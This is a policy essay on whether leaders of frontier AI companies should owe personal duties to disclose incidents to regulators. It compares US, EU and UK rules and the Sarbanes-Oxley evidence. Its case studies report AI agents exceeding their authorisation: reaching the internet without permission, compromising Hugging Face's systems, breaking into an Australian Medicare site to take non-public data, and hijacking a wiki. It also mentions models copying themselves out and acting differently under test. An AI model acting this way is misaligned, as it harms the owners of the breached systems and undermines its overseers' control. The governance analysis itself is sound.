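On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It places no legal duty on the executives to tell the government anything, and gives regulators no way to punish them for withholding information.

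### The measures side by side

The SB 1047 row describes the text of June 2024, before Wiener removed the perjury clause.

| Measure | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Who is punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | The developer, with a senior officer signing the certificate | A yearly date; an incident, within 72 hours | The developer, by civil penalty; the officer, for perjury |
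| SB 53, California (in force) | The developer | An incident, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; a new model; internal-use summaries, normally every three months | The developer, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | The developer | An incident, within 72 hours | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Act and code of practice, EU (in force) | The provider | A serious incident, within 2 to 15 days under the code | The provider, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
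| FRONTIER Act, US (in committee in September 2026) | The developer; outside auditors and verifiers sign their own reports | An incident, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; a new model; internal-use summaries, normally every three months | The developer, up to $1 million per violation per day; individuals only for defying an emergency order |
| ARI plan, US (proposal) | The developer, which names a responsible officer | Each quarter; a material change in automated research, within four business days; safety incidents, promptly | The developer, including for knowingly false statements |
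| White House accord, US (voluntary) | Nobody, in law | No legal trigger | Nobody |

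## The arguments for and against a personal duty on AI developers' leaders

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for applying the UK's openness rules to the leaders of AI companies. Some proposals come close, and a few existing laws are relevant, but most of the arguments on either side have to be inferred from finance and from how AI companies handled their incidents in 2026.

### Proposals that come close

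*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a named person at each AI company be responsible for every consequential decision, with a written record of who challenged it. It argues that an AI system is under control only if some person can spot a serious problem and stop the system, and has "something to lose by not doing so". The threat of a ban or a fine would give that person something to lose. But the proposal starts with companies voluntarily publishing who holds these powers. The named person would have no duty to tell a regulator anything, and the paper leaves penalties to later contracts and laws. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way.

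The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also has a named officer without a duty to disclose.

UK law already goes further with social media and other online companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company then withholds the information or lies, the manager commits a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. This is a precedent for making technology executives personally answerable to a regulator, but only for information it has requested.

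The recorded opposition is to a narrower proposal. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the UK's financial regulators asked a few years ago whether AI needed its own named responsibility under the Senior Managers Regime, and that the feedback was against it. The question concerned financial firms that use AI, and a bank that sees no need for a separate AI responsibility may still accept the duties its managers already have.

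### What a personal duty could add

A fine on a company falls mostly on its shareholders, while a ban would fall on the executive who made the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, a month's delay in reporting an incident could cost the smallest of the top-tier developers about 0.6% of three years' revenue, which an executive might treat as a business expense.

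A personal duty could also help an executive who disagrees with her colleagues. Suppose the head of safety at an AI company wants to tell the regulator that a model has copied itself to an outside server, and the chief executive wants to wait until a funding round closes. If only the company has a duty, its lawyer may disagree with her about what that duty requires. If she has a duty of her own, she can say that staying quiet would put her in breach, and her colleagues can't vote to release her from it. The duty could have this effect even if the regulator never brought a case, but nobody is likely to measure the effect because it would happen in private meetings.

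Another argument for a personal duty is that it could cover events that no list of incidents mentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI engineers noticed in May 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were communicating and reaching the internet without authorisation. The company understood what this meant only after an audit in July, by which time agents had compromised parts of another AI company's systems, those of Hugging Face. The activity seen in May might not have met any statute's definition of a critical incident, but a regulator could well have expected to hear about it.

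Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give a general reason to prefer open-ended duties for now. Detailed rules are easier to enforce but can go out of date quickly, and the risks from the most capable AI are poorly understood and changing fast. They therefore recommend starting mostly with broad principles and probably making them more specific over time.

That is a good argument for a duty to report whatever the regulator would reasonably expect to hear, but a law could impose that duty on the company alone, as Principle 11 does. The case for making the duty personal therefore has to rest on penalties and on disagreements inside the company.

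### What the duty would need in order to work

#### A supervisor to tell

A bank executive with bad news can call a supervisor who already knows the bank, but most AI executives have no such person to call. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this is not supervision. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay and has escalating powers, up to stopping the bank from doing something, while an evaluator can only observe and warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and giving them the power to halt certain actions.

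ARI proposes that a government team examine each developer's safety practices, on the model of the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest US banks. A small agency could keep staff at each developer, because the plan covers only a handful of companies, while the FCA regulates around 35,500 firms.

The lack of a supervisor is therefore a reason to create one before the personal duty or along with it. A supervisor could also make the duty less useful, because one that can read the company's internal messages depends less on executives to volunteer information. But close supervision has not made candour unnecessary in finance. The FSA was supervising Achilles Macris's office at JPMorgan unusually closely when he let it hear a misleading account of the bank's losses.

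#### A job to ban people from

The FCA can ban people because it controls who may work in regulated finance. An AI company needs no authorisation to operate, and its executives need no regulator's approval.

US courts can already bar people from serving as officers or directors of public companies, and US bank regulators can remove bankers and ban them from the industry. Congress could fairly easily create a similar power over the leaders of companies that train AI models above a certain size.

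Founders are a harder problem, because they may control a company through their shares. Crispin Odey used his majority shareholding to remove the committee that was about to discipline him. A founder banned from running an AI company could still help choose the next chief executive, unless the ban also restricted how they voted their shares. A banned researcher could take a job abroad, or at a company just below the size threshold.

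#### Agreement on what to report

The words "reasonably expect" are usable in finance partly because banks and their supervisors have dealt with each other for decades. A bank obviously has to report a capital shortfall, but it is less clear whether an AI company should report that a model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, so they want close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' capacity.

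A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by setting out in writing what it expects to be told, as the FSA did for JPMorgan in 2010. The law could list a few incidents that must be reported, add a general duty to report anything comparable, and punish executives only for unreasonable omissions. In the early years, that limit would probably excuse almost every executive who failed to report something outside the list.

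Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. That seems fair for companies with large legal departments, but less obviously so for one person who could lose her career over a judgement about something nobody has seen before. Clear guidance therefore matters more when the duty is personal.

### How it could backfire

#### Executives who prefer not to know

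An executive who must report what she knows may avoid learning about problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that governance of the Japanese nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Critical safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures. Executives at an AI company could similarly limit what they know by asking for oral briefings or short summaries, or by sending awkward findings to lawyers first.

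The UK rules guard against this by holding senior managers responsible for broken reporting lines and ordinary staff responsible for withholding information from the firm. A law that copied only Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, which requires senior managers to volunteer information to regulators, would be much easier to evade.

An AI company may also have a problem that nobody there knows about, because agents can do something alarming in a test and leave the only evidence in logs that no human has read. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that every agent should have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose and an expiry date. They propose this to keep control of agents, but it would also identify someone who could owe a personal duty when an agent does something unexpected.

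#### Too many reports, or careful ones that reveal little

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that with too much personal exposure, "people choose the easiest decision to defend". They give the example of a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by refusing the sick. An executive deciding what to tell a regulator may likewise find that reporting everything is the easiest choice to defend.

A legal duty to report has led to defensive reporting elsewhere in UK finance. Staff at banks and some other businesses can commit a crime by failing to report a suspicion of money laundering, and the authorities receive well over 800,000 reports a year. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found in 2019 that many reports were of poor quality and that some people reported mainly to protect themselves.

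The volume of reports is a smaller worry with AI developers because the duty would cover only a few companies. Even if each sent a report every working day, a small team could read them all. Disciplinary penalties also frighten people less than prison does, so they would probably prompt fewer unnecessary reports.

Reports that lawyers have edited until they reveal little are harder to prevent. The general counsel of Barclays drafted the letter about Jes Staley and Jeffrey Epstein, and it left the regulator worse informed than no letter would have. One remedy is to let AI executives meet the duty through early, informal disclosure. If a ten-minute phone call could be enough, lawyers would have less to draft. The FCA thought that Macris could have met his duty with a general indication of concern, without every figure.

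#### Blaming the wrong person

A company might give the duty to a head of safety with an impressive title but little power, then blame her when something goes wrong. JPMorgan's settlement, for example, described Macris's conduct more harshly than the FCA's later finding against him did.

Rule 4 applies to every director of a UK firm, so a board cannot leave the duty to one employee. The regulator must also prove that each person was at fault. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge people on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not on whether the outcome was good. They concede that a complex failure cannot always be traced to one person.

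A duty to disclose is probably less likely to produce scapegoats than a duty to prevent failures. Experts could argue for years about whether a head of safety could have stopped a model escaping, but her emails would usually show whether she knew it had escaped and whether she told anyone.

### Limits in the US Constitution

Most frontier developers that such a law would target are American, and the Constitution restricts what the government can make people say.

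The Fifth Amendment protects people, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. A company therefore can't refuse to report an incident on the grounds that the report might lead to its prosecution, but an executive with a personal duty sometimes could. The protection would be strongest for executives who had committed a crime, and they are also the most likely to hide something.

The right to avoid self-incrimination would not defeat the duty altogether. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers in an accident to stop and give their names, partly because the law regulated driving in general and did not target people suspected of crimes. A duty to report AI incidents looks similar. In the UK, the FCA accepts the right to avoid self-incrimination as a good reason for not answering.

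The First Amendment limits the power of US governments to compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Confidential, factual reports to a safety regulator should be easier to defend, because banks and listed companies have made similar reports for decades. Requiring developers to publish opinions about a model's dangers would be legally riskier.

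The US Constitution also bars vague laws, and courts apply that rule most strictly to crimes. An American version of "reasonably expect" would be safer from a vagueness challenge with civil penalties and written guidance than with prison sentences. None of this seems to prevent such a duty for AI executives, but no court has ruled on one.

### What happened when US executives had to sign

The best evidence about personal responsibility for disclosure comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' reports and to say whether the controls over those reports work. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the certification was wilful.

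Weeks before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had ordered the leaders of more than 900 of the largest companies to swear to their recent accounts, and most had to do so by 14 August 2002. Investors could see which companies had signed, so share prices should have moved if investors learned anything new from the signatures.

*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared share prices and trading around the certifications and found essentially no effect. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order, and found that their shares rose 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected when they certified. Banks are hard for outsiders to understand, so certification may have mattered more to their investors.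 AI developers are also hard to understand, but both studies measured what investors believed, not whether anyone became more honest.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined company accounts from 1987 to 2005 for signs that managers had manipulated profits. Manipulation through accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell, but managers increasingly changed real activities instead, for example by cutting research spending to reach a profit target. That is harder for an auditor to challenge, and nobody has to sign a false statement to do it. Many other things also changed between the periods before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signature requirement.

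The studies most relevant to executives staying silent about problems concern weaknesses in financial controls, which executives have to evaluate and companies have to disclose. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed the weaknesses while the errors were happening, and that share fell over time. Some executives may have missed the problems, but personal certification did not lead to most of the weaknesses being disclosed.

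Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found little sign that companies were punished for keeping quiet. After a company corrected its accounts, lawsuits and changes of management were more likely if it had disclosed the weaknesses beforehand, because the disclosure helped to show that managers had known about them.

This is the strongest evidence against relying on a personal duty alone, because executives learned that they could suffer more for candour than for silence. ARI's principle that developers should not be penalised merely for a truthful disclosure would help protect companies from the regulator, but it would not protect executives from their boards or shareholders' lawyers.

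Prosecutors also struggled to prove that executives knew their certifications were false. Richard Scrushy, founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their parts in the fraud and several testified against him, but he said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' civil case held him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The UK's openness rules avoid part of this difficulty because carelessness is enough to breach them and cases are not criminal.

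### Would the penalties deter anyone?

Staley's case gives a rough idea of what an executive stands to lose. He was fined £1.1 million and had to forgo £17.8 million after leaving Barclays, £18.9 million in total. An executive deciding whether to hide something would discount that total by the chance of getting caught.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected loss from the fine | Expected loss from the fine and forgone pay |
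|---|---|---|
| 1% | £11,000 | £189,000 |
| 5% | £55,000 | £945,000 |
| 10% | £111,000 | £1.9 million |
| One in three | £369,000 | £6.3 million |
| Certain | £1.1 million | £18.9 million |

One in three is a reasonable upper guess for the chance that a concealed AI incident comes to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come out in normal times. It studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Those companies had to find new auditors and faced extra scrutiny, which exposed old frauds. Nobody has made a similar estimate for concealed AI incidents. The chance of discovery may be lower, since fewer outsiders know what to look for.

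The fine alone looks like a weak deterrent at any likely rate of detection. Most of the deterrent comes from the pay Staley lost, which resulted from Barclays' decision about his deferred shares, not directly from the regulator. The larger figures probably overstate the deterrent, because Staley might also have lost his job and some of that money if he had told the truth in 2019.

Suppose the founder of an AI company owns £5 billion of its shares. Staley's entire loss would be less than 0.4% of that, like £1,900 to someone with £500,000. If disclosing an incident would reduce the company's value by 2%, it would cost the founder £100 million. By staying quiet, he avoids that loss unless someone finds out, in which case he bears both the loss and the penalty.

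The penalty would need to exceed £200 million to make silence a bad bet if the chance of discovery were one in three, and £900 million if it were one in ten. A penalty the size of Staley's would be enough only if the chance were above 84%.

The FCA's usual method would produce much smaller sums than these, because it starts from a person's income. A founder might draw a salary of £100,000 and receive no new shares. If the FCA took 30% of that income and doubled it, as it did with Odey, the fine would be £60,000.

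A ban could also take away a founder's control of a company they have spent years building, and founders who believe their work will change history may fear that more than any fine. No one can put a figure on that loss, but the ban matters far more to founders than the fine.

A hired executive has much more to lose than a founder, relative to her wealth, and gains much less from the company's silence. A head of security, for example, may have a large salary and shares that she will receive only if she stays. The duty would therefore probably influence the executives around a founder more than the founder. This is a reason to apply it to several executives, and to protect them if the founder wants them to keep quiet.

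### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The handling of this breach is a useful test because the company eventually disclosed it and government documents record the dates.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. On 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

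OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

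Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

The known internal record dates from 54 days after the breach, and the email came 29 days later. A duty to disclose could not have shortened the first 54 days much, because nobody may have known what to disclose, though better monitoring might have. A reporting rule could have shortened the remaining 29 days, throughout which the agency did not know about the hole in its website.

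#### What each rule would have required

Fortune (2026), writing about OpenAI's agents in early September, said that no US legislation required the company to disclose such incidents. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so it almost certainly did not apply. The EU's rules might have applied if the breach counted as a serious incident, but that is uncertain because the website was in Australia and OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI did report a different case to the European Commission, in which agents hijacked a German wiki.

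The table compares what happened with what three other rules would have required if they had applied to OpenAI.

| Rule | Who would have had to act | When | Whom they would have told |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI, if the breach counted as a loss of control | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, so by about 15 August | The US Department of Commerce |
| A company duty like Principle 11 | OpenAI | Soon after its staff understood the breach, around 12 August | Its regulator |
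| Personal duties like the UK's | The staff who found it, then the executive responsible | Staff promptly; the executive once they knew | Staff would tell the company; the executive would make sure the regulator knew |
| What happened | OpenAI's security team | 10 September | A public inbox at the agency |

None of the three would have required OpenAI to tell Australia directly. The regulator would probably have contacted the Australian government, but a law written with this case in mind should also require the developer to warn anyone whose systems its AI has broken into.

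The company duty and the personal duty would have taken effect at nearly the same time. The difference between them depends on when OpenAI's senior executives found out, which the published timeline does not settle. If one of them knew in mid-August, a personal duty would have given that person a reason to contact the regulator. If the security team kept the matter to itself, Rule 4 would have required nothing of the executives until they heard, and any fault would lie in the reporting lines beneath them.

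#### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Asked why the company had not contacted ministers at once, he said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

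This explanation is plausible, though it comes from the company and serves its interests. If it is right, staff misjudged the kind of event and were not trying to hide it. A clear rule on the company would probably have prevented that mistake. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations", and that the company had been trying to invent a standard for itself.

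A personal duty would still have required someone senior to ask whether a regulator would expect to hear that an AI agent had broken into a foreign government's health website, and the answer is clearly yes. Under the UK's standard, an executive who knew the facts and let a month go by without reporting them could be at fault even if they had not meant to hide them.

OpenAI changed its behaviour without either duty. KBC reports that when the company found another breach, involving the New South Wales government, it gave notice within 48 hours. By then the Medicare breach was public and the company was about to face, or had just faced, questions in parliament. Public embarrassment can make a company act quickly, but only after someone has found out about a breach.

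#### When someone asks a direct question

The personal duty would have been more useful in another exchange. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune. Ryan and Casar were not regulators, and OpenAI was free to refuse.

By late August, OpenAI's security team had already recorded the Medicare breach. If a regulator with a UK-style rulebook had instead put the same question to OpenAI then, anyone at the company who knew about the breach and helped prepare a reply that left it out could have been personally at fault, even if someone else signed the letter. Regulators have been much more successful at proving that kind of case than at punishing people who say nothing.

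Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the Australian hearing and sent Kwon instead. UK-style rules would not have required him to appear either, because they oblige people to be open with regulators, not parliaments.
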